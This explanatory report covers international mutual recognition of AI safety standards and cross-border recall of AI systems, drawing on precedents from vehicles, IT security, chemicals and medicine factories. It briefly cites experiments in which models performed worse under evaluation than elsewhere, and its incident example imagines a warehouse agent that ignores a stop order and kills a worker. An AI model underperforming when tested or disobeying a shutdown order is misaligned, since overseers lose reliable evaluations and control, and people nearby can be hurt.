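# International mutual recognition of AI safety standards and cross-border recall of AI systems

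## What are mutual recognition and recall, and why do they arise for AI?

Mutual recognition is an agreement between states to accept each other's safety requirements, or each other's test results and certificates, as sufficient for their own markets. A recall takes a product that people already use out of service. Governments have long used both for cars, aircraft and medicines. Recognition spares manufacturers from having to prove again in each country that a product is safe, and a recall limits the damage if it turns out not to be. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises both problems because a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build models that people use almost everywhere, while each government writes its own rules for them.

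### One model in four countries

An American company might run a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, on its own servers, while customers in Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan use it over the internet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of places that host no frontier developer, and these four markets show how much those rules differ.

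The European Union's AI Act, which applies in Germany, requires providers of the most capable models to do adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission's AI Office can fine providers that don't comply. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the US Commercial Service's guide *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a provider may have to identify, assess and reduce risks if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and the model meets further criteria, including a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. Draft guidelines that the law firm Baker Botts reviewed would also require the provider to send its results to the science ministry.

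Britain has no such duty. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests only the advanced models that companies choose to submit. Japan applies its guideline through government purchasing. A supplier to the government fills in check sheets and must pass one check before release and another after a major update. The guideline places no obligations on companies without government customers.

So the company may go through four sets of tests without needing to change the model between them. Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over whether a company can comply separately in each market, though both sides assume it releases the same model everywhere. On one view it can, because only the risk assessments and disclosures differ between markets. On the other view, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a company that adopts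 them for Europe adopts them for every market.

Suppose a tester in Seoul finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving harmful help. The same model is also in use in Berlin, London and Osaka, so the company has no faulty batch to trace, as a carmaker would with bad brakes. The problem also extends beyond the company's own customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one of them can spread to every application that depends on it.

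The same defect can still do very different amounts of harm in different countries. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes cancer detection algorithms that were trained on data from high-income countries and misdiagnose patients elsewhere because the data left out their skin tones and disease profiles. A regulator in a rich country could correctly approve such a system for its own patients, but the approval would not show that the system works for patients in Nairobi. Governments may also classify the same system differently. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) warns of systems that count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, and duplicated assessments are one result.

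### What a state accepts when it "recognises"

Most of the vocabulary comes from trade law, particularly the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty that limits how far product rules may obstruct imports. The treaty defines a technical regulation as a mandatory rule on product characteristics or production methods, and a standard as a voluntary one from a recognised body. Conformity assessment is any procedure for determining whether a product meets the requirements, such as sampling, testing or inspection. Accreditation is formal confirmation that a body is competent to carry out conformity assessment, and the treaty requires states to take it into account when judging a foreign laboratory's competence.

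States that want to stop repeating each other's work have a few options. They can harmonise, which means making their rules or standards the same. They can also keep different rules and make a finding of equivalence, which means that the other state's rules reach the same level of protection. Such a finding can be one-sided, and the state that made it can withdraw it. The treaty requires members only to give "positive consideration" to equivalence. Article 7.6 of the trade agreement between Britain and India, in *UK India CETA Chapter 7 Technical Barriers to Trade*, goes further by requiring a party that declines to accept the other's regulation to give its reasons on request. Another option is mutual recognition, which runs in both directions and rests on an agreement.

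"Mutual recognition" can mean that countries accept each other's requirements, or only each other's test results. If Germany and South Korea accepted each other's requirements, a model that satisfied Korean law could be sold in Germany without further checks. If they accepted only each other's test results, the model would still have to satisfy EU law, but a Korean laboratory could do the testing and Germany would accept its report, which would avoid a second round of tests.

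The EU has chosen the shallower kind of mutual recognition. Recital 127 of the AI Act favours mutual recognition of conformity assessment results wherever the assessing body is located, provided that a foreign body meets the Act's requirements and the EU has concluded an agreement to that effect. Article 39 gives this arrangement legal form. A Korean laboratory working under such an agreement would check AI systems against European requirements.

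Even the shallow version of mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's test results, is difficult for AI. A test result is useful abroad only if someone has defined what counts as passing, and Schwab and colleagues found that most of the instruments they examined name a kind of test without setting the threshold, the benchmark or the failure condition. A ministry in another country can then learn from a certificate that a model underwent red-teaming (a deliberate search for weaknesses), but it learns little about the results.

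### Withdrawal, recall and suspension

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines both withdrawal and recall. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop an AI system "in the supply chain being made available on the market", and it leaves systems already in use where they are. A recall, which also covers systems already in use, is any measure that aims at a system's "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use".

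Disabling is the part of the Act's definition of recall that matters for AI, because customers have no copy of a hosted model to return. A provider can recall the model by cutting off customers' access, without touching anything they own.

The wording covers systems "made available to deployers", but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. It therefore fits business customers, such as a bank, better than private ones, such as a student asking a chatbot about homework. Both definitions also refer to AI systems, whereas the Act treats general-purpose AI models, which other firms can build into many systems of their own, as a separate category.

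Article 3 does not define suspension, which ordinarily means a temporary stop while somebody checks the facts. On the first day, a customer may be unable to tell a suspension from a recall. Either can cross borders, as the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did.

How much these measures can achieve depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls, so the provider can switch it off for everyone or for one country. An embedded model sits inside another product, such as a car or a medical scanner, and reaching it may require the product's maker. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. Its developer can remove the file from its own website, which is a withdrawal, but cannot disable the copies that people have already saved.

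### Why recognition needs recall

Suppose Japan decides to rely on British test results. It saves money and its experts' time, but it no longer has independent evidence about the model, and perhaps no longer has staff who know the model well. If the British testers discover six months later that their method missed a serious flaw, Japan's acceptance of the model was as mistaken as Britain's. To correct that mistake, Japan needs to hear about the flaw within days, and it needs either a legal power to order a stop or a provider that will respond to a request.

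Trust in a laboratory has to last as long as people use what it approved. Trade law already partly reflects this idea. Before accepting results from a foreign body, members of the World Trade Organization may look for "adequate and enduring technical competence" in that body, and they may still make reasonable spot checks on their own territory.

Mutual recognition depends on recall more than recall depends on mutual recognition. States can warn each other about dangerous systems without accepting each other's approvals. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other machines, recommends roughly this approach, with compatible safety evidence and investigation procedures but no automatic recognition of foreign approvals. Some trust in foreign tests still helps, because a health ministry that receives a warning from abroad has to decide whether to believe it before cutting off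 its own hospitals' access to the system.

Few governments have arrangements for either mutual recognition or cross-border recall. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* graded the preparedness of 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement, which were graded together as one indicator. The share was also below 30% for notifying other countries of risks and holding joint exercises, and about a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses at all. These grades would not reflect confidential channels between governments, so actual preparedness may be somewhat better.

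Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU had one that could act on its own findings. In the four-country example, the British institute might discover the flaw first, but it could only ask the company to fix it.

### Acting together or alone

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sets out four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, regulatory arbitrage (firms moving to wherever the rules are laxest), unequal capacity to govern, and friction between incompatible national rules. Some of these factors apply much more strongly than others to recognition and recall.

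Cross-border harm is the strongest reason, as the jailbreak in Seoul shows. Arbitrage is harder to judge. A firm with a hosted model has little need to move, since it can serve users from almost anywhere, so the practical question is whether the users' government can enforce its rules against the firm. South Korea has addressed this on its own. According to the US Commercial Service, a foreign provider with no Korean office may have to appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of three thresholds, such as an average of a million daily users in the country. A country with a large market can make such demands, but one with a small market risks the company leaving instead of complying.

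Poorer states have less capacity to test AI systems, which gives them a reason to want recognition, even if it is one-sided. A government with no testers of its own may have no results to use unless it accepts foreign ones. The World Internet Conference found stable arrangements for red-teaming and safety audits in fewer than 40% of the 24 countries it counted, and high-income countries were well ahead of the rest in overall readiness.

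Mutual recognition would also reduce duplicated costs, which is probably the argument that companies make most often and, for frontier models, the weakest of the four. The best available figures come from a small, local sample. *SCITUS* (2026) gathered data from 15 Canadian organisations, most of them public bodies, and found that assessing each AI system took three to four weeks per jurisdiction, with four jurisdictions on average. Between 60 and 70% of the content in the separate sets of documents overlapped. Outside experts, where an organisation needed them, cost $45,000 to $75,000 per system. Those sums are significant for a small firm but tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a state-of-the-art model costs to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For frontier models, the bigger problem is that skilled government testers are few and may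 spend their time repeating each other's work.

But there is also a respectable case for leaving each state to decide. According to the same report, coordination constrains sovereignty and leaves less room for regulatory experiments, and negotiations among countries with different values can be slow. Trade law lets governments protect health and safety at the levels they consider appropriate. Oweke regards the rush to write domestic rules as a natural response to a technology that affects many but is developed by only a few.

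Experimentation deserves more weight than it usually gets, because nobody yet knows which tests work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current evaluations as unreliable guides to both what models can do and how they tend to behave, and notes experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than in other settings. While evaluations remain unreliable, four teams testing one model in four ways are more likely to catch a flaw than one team whose verdict the other three copy, so some of the duplicate testing improves safety.

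Dennis and colleagues assess nine policy areas and see strong benefits from international action on model evaluations and incident monitoring, but lower or mixed benefits in areas such as data privacy and bias mitigation. Their assessment is a reasoned judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the two activities on which recognition and recall depend are among those where states have most to gain from working together.

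## How do states accept each other's safety approvals for other products?

### What trade law asks of an importing state

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade places limited duties on members to accept each other's technical regulations and test results. Article 2.7 requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting a foreign technical regulation, but they need accept it only if they are satisfied that it fulfils the objectives of their own. Article 6.1 is firmer on test results, which members must accept "whenever possible", even when the foreign procedure differs from theirs, provided they are satisfied that it gives an equivalent assurance. Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks. Because the importing state decides whether it is satisfied, an exporter has little to enforce.

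A state can accept foreign results without a treaty. A WTO booklet (2014) reprints an indicative list of approaches by the committee that oversees the agreement. Besides agreements between governments, the list includes voluntary arrangements between laboratories, reliance on accreditation, one-sided recognition of foreign results and suppliers' own declarations.

The rule for food, animal and plant health is worded much more strongly. Under Article 4 of the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement), members "shall accept" each other's measures as equivalent if the exporting state "objectively demonstrates" that its measures reach the importing state's chosen level of protection. A country that controls salmonella by vaccinating hens could in principle sell eggs to one that relies on washing them. But the importing state both chooses the level of protection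 and judges whether the exporting state has proved its case. Governments have made only a few dozen equivalence decisions under the agreement since 1995, so the stronger wording seems to have changed little.

### When the product is a service

The agreement on technical barriers covers goods, so it applies to a robot with an AI model inside. Providing a hosted model to customers abroad, however, looks like the cross-border supply of a service, which falls under the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS). When a customer in Munich sends text to a server in Oregon and receives text back, no product crosses the border. In 2005, WTO adjudicators applied GATS to services sold over the internet in a dispute about American restrictions on online gambling. But WTO members have never settled how to classify digital products in general, and a model that customers download as a file is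 harder to classify than one they use through a website.

If a hosted model is a service, GATS Article VII permits recognition but does not require it. A state may recognise requirements that a supplier has met in another country, or licences and certificates obtained there, either by agreement or on its own. It must then give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable arrangement or to show that their own requirements deserve the same treatment. It must also notify the WTO and may not use recognition to discriminate between countries. So if Japan recognised British assessments of hosted models, it would have to give Canada a chance to show that Canadian assessments were just as good.

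Article VII concerns the authorisation, licensing and certification of service *suppliers*. That wording easily covers a certificate that a company manages safety properly, but it covers a test report on one of the company's models only if read generously.

Data protection offers some support for such a reading. Under EU law, the European Commission can find that another country protects personal data adequately, and companies may then send data there without further safeguards. Saluste (2025), in *Cross-Border ‘Data Adequacy’ Frameworks under GATS Article VII*, argues that these findings amount to recognition under the article because they automatically authorise suppliers to handle European data. At the time of writing, the EU had made such findings for 15 jurisdictions, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. An earlier scholar had applied the article only to the American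 arrangement, the one that relies on certification. The question remains open, partly because no WTO member, including the EU, has notified the organisation of an adequacy decision.

Adequacy decisions also show how fragile one-sided recognition can be. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement with the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, both times because of American surveillance law. Companies that had relied on either arrangement then needed another legal basis for their data transfers.

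### Cars: one approval, dozens of markets

Trade law leaves states to set up recognition systems themselves, and the one for vehicles is among the oldest and deepest. It is based on the 1958 Agreement, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers. The United Nations lists 20 June 1959 as the date the agreement entered into force. It had 62 state parties by June 2026, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Separate UN Regulations set the technical requirements, each covering a subject such as brakes or headlamps.

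A manufacturer that wants to sell a new headlamp applies for type approval, a government's certificate that the design meets the rules, in one country that applies the headlamp regulation. The current treaty text (United Nations, 2016) lets that country's approval authority designate laboratories, known as technical services, to do the testing. The country must assess those laboratories against standards annexed to the treaty. Before granting approval, the authority must also verify that the factory can keep producing headlamps identical to the one that passed.

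Every other country that applies the regulation must then let the headlamp onto its market "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". They can keep their own national rules, but must accept the UN approval as an alternative. They only have to accept approvals under the latest version of a regulation, although an amendment can keep older approvals acceptable for a time.

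The treaty provides a remedy when a product approved by a foreign authority doesn't meet the requirements. If Japan finds such a fault in headlamps with a Dutch approval, it informs the Dutch authority, which must make sure the fault is corrected. If the headlamps breach the technical requirements, the Dutch authority must also inform all the other parties immediately. Any of them may then ban the sale and use of the headlamps until the fault is corrected. The Netherlands has three months to make the headlamps comply before it must suspend or withdraw the approval. It can have up to three more months unless another country applying the regulation objects.

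States can also limit what they sign up to. When Cambodia joined in February 2026, it declared that no regulation would bind it until further notice, in a statement reproduced in the United Nations' *Cambodia* (2026). Uzbekistan had joined a few months earlier and excluded eleven regulations, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. A country can stop applying a regulation with one year's notice. New regulations need a four-fifths majority in committee, and they fail if more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. A country that loses the vote can still decline to apply the new regulation.

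The United States has not joined the mutual recognition agreement for vehicles. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, so other countries have no prior government approval to recognise. The United States, Canada and China instead take part in a 1998 agreement that, as CTV News explains, is similar but does not include mutual recognition.

#### Software that changes after approval

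Type approval rests on the assumption that cars on the road match the version that was approved, which may no longer hold if the manufacturer can change the braking software overnight. UN Regulation 156, in force since 22 January 2021 according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), therefore adds an audit of how the manufacturer handles updates.

The manufacturer must set up a software update management system that covers both development and the period after the car leaves the factory. The system has to identify, among other things, whether an update affects anything the authority approved, because such an update may need a new review. According to *Software updates*, published by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, RDW or a laboratory it designates audits the system. RDW then issues a certificate for at most three years, with continuing checks during that time. The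 vehicle type must also meet separate requirements. The regulation, available in an English copy on Lexploria, requires the authority to keep the approval documents available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

This spares the authority from approving every small patch. It also means other countries rely on the manufacturer to classify its updates honestly and on one authority to notice if it doesn't.

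#### Automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for cars that drive themselves, which would extend mutual recognition to a product much closer to an AI model. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object, so draft Regulation 185 can't become binding under that treaty before the end of January 2027. More than half of the 62 parties voted on the draft, and all of those backed it. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the same requirements to the 1998 agreement.

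A self-driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. According to UN News, manufacturers must, among other things, have an audited safety management system, provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads, and continuously monitor the cars once they are in use. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the UN vehicle rules rely more on the management system, monitoring and the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The remark is in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page on a website that catalogues UN vehicle papers. Two authorities could reasonably disagree about the same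 safety case, whereas competent laboratories measuring the same headlamp should get the same number. Under the 1958 Agreement, approval by one authority would open the markets of all the countries applying the regulation, even if another authority would have refused it.

Regulators are aware of this, and in November 2026 they produced a guidance document meant to harmonise how authorities apply the rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Papers from the previous weeks show that much remains unsettled (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Britain found requirements in the text with no matching provision for assessing them. Japan warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause in "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The Netherlands proposed auditing how manufacturers develop and change their AI models, partly to avoid approving every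 model update again.

### IT security: a certificate for one version

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers both software and hardware such as smart cards. Security agencies from Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States set it up in 1998, and about thirty countries now take part. The Common Criteria are a shared catalogue of security requirements and a method for evaluating products against them.

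A company that makes a firewall, for example, writes down what the firewall is supposed to protect and against which threats. A licensed laboratory, accredited under the international standard for testing laboratories, then evaluates the firewall against those claims. A national certification body supervises the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Experts from other member countries periodically check the certification body by following real evaluations. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them, which suits governments that buy secure products but have no laboratories.

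Members agree to recognise each other's certificates, but they don't have to buy the certified products, and they can add requirements for sensitive uses. The arrangement is not legally binding. A member can decline to recognise a certificate if recognition would conflict with its own law, and it can leave the arrangement by giving notice.

Evaluations come in seven levels of depth, and the arrangement's members originally recognised certificates up to level four. A revision in 2014 cut this to level two for most products. The members wanted comparable and reproducible results, which general-purpose evaluations at the higher levels had not reliably delivered because they left a lot to the evaluator's judgement. Recognition above level two now depends on a profile for the product type, such as network devices, in which experts from several countries have agreed on exactly what to test.

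A certificate applies to a particular version of a product in a particular configuration. If the company makes a minor change, it can submit an impact analysis, and the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version. A major change requires another evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse some of its earlier work. Security software needs frequent patches, so a customer may have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a patched version that is not yet certified.

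### Chemicals: accepting data but not conclusions

Mutual Acceptance of Data, a system run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), requires governments to accept less than the vehicle treaty does. It began with a binding decision of the OECD's council in 1981. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's Test Guidelines and principles of Good Laboratory Practice when it tests a chemical, other members must accept the data when they assess the chemical, but they can draw different conclusions from it. Germany could ban a pesticide on the basis of a Japanese study that Japan considered reassuring, but it couldn't require anyone to repeat the study in Germany.

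The Test Guidelines set out how to do each experiment, such as how long to expose fish to a substance and what to measure. Good Laboratory Practice is meant to keep the work honest and orderly by requiring a written study plan, an independent quality check within the laboratory, and records complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened. American regulators had introduced similar rules in the 1970s, after investigators found invented and unreliable results at Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory.

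A national monitoring authority inspects the laboratories in its country. Inspectors from other countries evaluate the monitoring authority on site, roughly once a decade. If a regulator doubts a particular study, it can ask the authority in the country of origin to audit it. This lets the regulator act on one suspicious report without rejecting everything from that country.

The OECD's members, just under forty countries, take part by virtue of membership. Several non-members, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have also joined. A newcomer must accept other countries' data while it builds its own inspection programme, but they don't have to accept its data until a team has evaluated that programme. Members have little room to opt out, but the duty applies only to data that meet both sets of rules, and a regulator can still ask for tests that nobody has done.

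The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year after running costs. Most of the saving comes from companies not having to repeat tests, since one set of long, expensive animal studies can serve every market. The amount is less certain than the source of the saving, because it depends on what companies believe other countries would have demanded.

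### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The European Union and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998, and it entered into force that December. It had a general framework and six annexes, on telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational craft, medical devices and the inspection of medicine factories. In most sectors each side kept its own rules, and the other side's laboratories would test products against them. The EU AI Act envisages the same arrangement for foreign assessment bodies.

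The telecommunications and electromagnetic annexes came into use fairly smoothly because the requirements were technical and measurable, and the American regulator was willing to rely on laboratories that European governments had designated.

Mutual recognition between the United States and the EU went badly for electrical safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides which laboratories may certify equipment used at work in the country. Trade negotiators had promised recognition, but OSHA wasn't prepared to take a European government's word for a laboratory's competence and wanted to assess each one itself, as it did with American laboratories. To the Europeans, this was hardly recognition at all. American exporters had little reason to press for a compromise, because manufacturers can declare for themselves that most electrical products meet EU rules.

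The medical devices annex stalled during its confidence-building period. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to confirm that private European certification bodies could apply American requirements, which took staff time on both sides. The annex also covered only some types of device, so companies had limited reason to use it.

The annex on medicine factories at first seemed likely to end the same way. It gave the FDA three years to decide whether the inspectorates of the EU's then fifteen member states were equivalent to its own. The period ended in 2001 without a general finding of equivalence, and for more than a decade afterwards American and European inspectors continued to visit many of the same factories.

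Medicine production had meanwhile spread to countries such as India and China, and both sides wanted to send inspectors there instead of to well-run plants in each other's territory. In 2012 the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to rely on inspections by foreign regulators. From 2014 FDA staff observed the audits that European inspectorates carry out on one another, which let them see how inspectors worked in practice as well as what the law required. The EU also assessed the FDA.

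The two sides adopted a revised annex in 2017. That November the FDA began relying on inspectorates in eight member states, and it added others as it completed its assessments. It recognised the last of them, Slovakia's, in July 2019, more than 21 years after the two sides signed the original agreement. Each side now normally uses the other's inspection reports but can still send its own inspectors when it sees a reason. The annex doesn't oblige either side to approve a medicine because the other has done so, and it initially excluded some products, including human vaccines.

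The delay had a lot to do with the negotiators' decision in 1998 to set a deadline and expect trust to follow. After 2014 the agencies watched each other work and recognized inspectorates one at a time.

### How the four systems compare

| System | What states recognise | How they build trust | What happens when the product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 Agreement (vehicles) | Another government's type approval, as sufficient for sale | Shared regulations, assessed laboratories, factory checks, and a right to ban faulty products | The authority extends the approval or grants a new one; for software, it also audits the manufacturer's update process |
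| Common Criteria (IT security) | A security certificate for a particular version | Accredited laboratories, and foreign experts who examine each certification body | Minor changes need an impact analysis; major ones need a new evaluation |
| Mutual Acceptance of Data (chemicals) | Test data, but not the conclusion | Detailed test methods, laboratory inspections, and foreign evaluation of the inspectors | The data stay valid for the substance tested; a different substance needs its own data |
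| EU-US agreement (medicine factories) | Factory inspection reports | Observed audits of each inspectorate | Inspectors return to the factory periodically; changes to the medicine go to each regulator separately |

### What the successes share, and what software lacks

Recognition has worked where states first agreed on detailed test methods. The Test Guidelines for chemicals are the clearest case, and the Common Criteria members moved in the same direction when they limited recognition in 2014. An agreed method also makes mistakes easier to detect, because if two laboratories follow the same instructions and get different results, one of them has probably made an error.

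Somebody also has to keep checking the testers. For chemicals, IT security and medicine factories, foreign experts examine the national body. The vehicle system has less of this and relies more on other countries to find faulty products on their own markets, which they can do because anyone can buy a headlamp and measure it.

The agency that will take the blame for an accident has to be willing, too. The same agreement with the EU bound both OSHA and the FDA, and it made little difference until the FDA had legal authority, evidence and a use for the inspectors it would free up. It probably helps that none of the systems requires unconditional trust. The more a state has to accept, the more it seems to want a way out. The vehicle treaty, which requires the most, lets countries decline whole regulations.

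Software can meet some of these conditions. Governments can accredit software laboratories and observe each other's evaluations, and the Common Criteria members have done both for years. But software keeps changing after approval, while a chemical has the same structure in Brazil as in Germany and a headlamp leaves the factory in its final form. The Common Criteria deal with change by tying each certificate to one version, which works tolerably for a smart card but poorly for anything that needs a patch every month. The provider of a hosted model can replace it between one question and the next, and a foreign regulator may have no way to tell whether the current model is the one the laboratory tested.

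Under Regulation 156, countries can avoid this problem by recognising an audit of how a company makes changes, without examining each change. But this works best when the authority can identify which changes matter. An engineer can usually tell whether an update affects the brakes, but retraining an AI model can alter its behaviour in ways nobody intended, so the company may not know which earlier test results still hold.

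States also lack agreed methods for assessing safety, and this gap is wider for AI than for ordinary software. The automated driving rules will be an early test of whether recognition can work without fixed pass marks. On 15 October 2026, regulators held the first workshop on applying the rules, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, so that authorities could start comparing their interpretations before the first approvals arrive.

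## Which AI safety rules could states recognise, and what does the law already allow?

The new rules for self-driving cars specify how well the car must drive. Most other AI rules set out how a company should organise its safety work but let the company decide what result is good enough. A state that recognises such a rule accepts that the company has followed a procedure, but still has to find out whether the model is safe.

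### Rules for companies and rules for models

An assessor can check a product, a process, a management system or the people doing the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from Europe's main standards bodies, makes these distinctions for AI. They are also useful for sorting the existing rules, nearly all of which are about the company.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages AI rather than how its models behave. To get a certificate, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess how its systems could affect people, and audit itself regularly. An outside auditor checks that it does these things. A company could in principle hold the certificate even if its model explains how to make a nerve agent. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risks, but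 companies can't be certified against it.

American state laws work similarly. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the framework must include the developer's own capability thresholds, and the developer may not lie about whether it complies. California can therefore punish a company for breaking the commitments in its framework, but not for making those commitments weak.

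New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53. An earlier version would have regulated the model itself, by barring developers from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final amendments, which the governor signed in March 2026, removed that rule.

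Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Of the three state laws, it could be the most useful to a foreign government, because an auditor's report is easier to rely on than a company's account of itself.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires more of a company that signs its safety chapter than SB 53 does. The company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept from its most capable models, test them, and send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. But the company still proposes the acceptance criteria. South Korea's AI Basic Act likewise doesn't specify how far providers of the largest models must reduce the risks.

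#### The few rules about results

China has gone furthest in setting numerical thresholds. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements under which providers of generative AI must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of these questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025.

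The rule behind that test is the most measurable AI rule, and a foreign laboratory could repeat the test and get a number. But the rule is also one of the hardest to recognise abroad, because the questions cover political content that the Chinese government forbids as well as discrimination and privacy. Few other governments would want to certify a model for refusing to discuss Chinese politics.

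The EU has a newer rule about what AI systems produce. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for that purpose, and systems where such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An assessor could test a system by trying to make it produce such material, but the regulation sets no maximum failure rate.

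More rules about results may come from Europe's harmonised standards, which are voluntary technical standards requested by the Commission. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's official journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or in hiring, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the standards are supposed to set out how to show this. CEN and CENELEC are also drafting a quality-management standard for the Act, prEN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001 was not written to show compliance with European law. The work is late, and the EU gave the delay as a reason for postponing the requirements themselves.

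| Instrument | What the company must do | What the model must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run an AI management system that outsiders can audit | No fixed level |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents; Illinois adds annual audits | No fixed level |
| EU code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to the AI Office | A level that the company proposes |
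| EU rules for high-risk systems | Manage risk and quality, and keep records | "Appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| EU ban on sexual abuse imagery | Install adequate safeguards | Reliable prevention, without a set failure rate |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Identify, assess and reduce risks of the largest models | No fixed level |
| China's generative AI requirements | Test the service and its training data | Minimum pass rates for answers and refusals |

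UNECE's *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024), which sets out a voluntary arrangement between regulators, says that no standard can describe what an AI system does well enough for compliance to show that the product is safe. Its reasons are that assessors can't look inside these systems and that the systems may behave differently in similar conditions.

The first reason is a little too strong, since a provider can give assessors privileged access, but the second is sound. UNECE proposes that assessors list the hazards and the situations a system could face, estimate how severe and frequent the harm would be in each, test the most likely and most dangerous situations, and then judge the remaining risk. Regulators could disagree about that final judgement as much as they could about the safety case for a self-driving car.

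States could start recognising foreign audits of companies fairly soon, but they would have to agree on pass marks before recognising each other's judgements of whether a model is safe. A ministry in Tokyo that trusts a foreign audit can skip inspecting the company's risk department and spend its time examining the model.

### One death, three reports

A worked example shows how much these laws differ on incident reports, even though reports look like the easiest part to share because every regulator wants to know roughly the same facts.

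Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large American developer learns that an agent built on its frontier model has caused a worker's death in a warehouse near Munich. The agent was running the warehouse's lifts, did not stop when ordered to, and crushed the worker. The warehouse operator has since disconnected the agent. The developer has signed the EU code of practice.

| | California | New York | European Union |
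|---|---|---|---|
| Why the developer must report | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | The same | A death to which the model contributed, directly or indirectly |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery: 16 March | 72 hours: 4 March | 10 days after learning of the model's involvement: 11 March |
| If people are still in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours | No special deadline, but 2 days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption |
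| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the Californian trigger and deadline, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the 24-hour rule. New York's triggers and both its deadlines are in *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The number of days comes from the code, so a developer that hasn't signed it has no fixed deadline.

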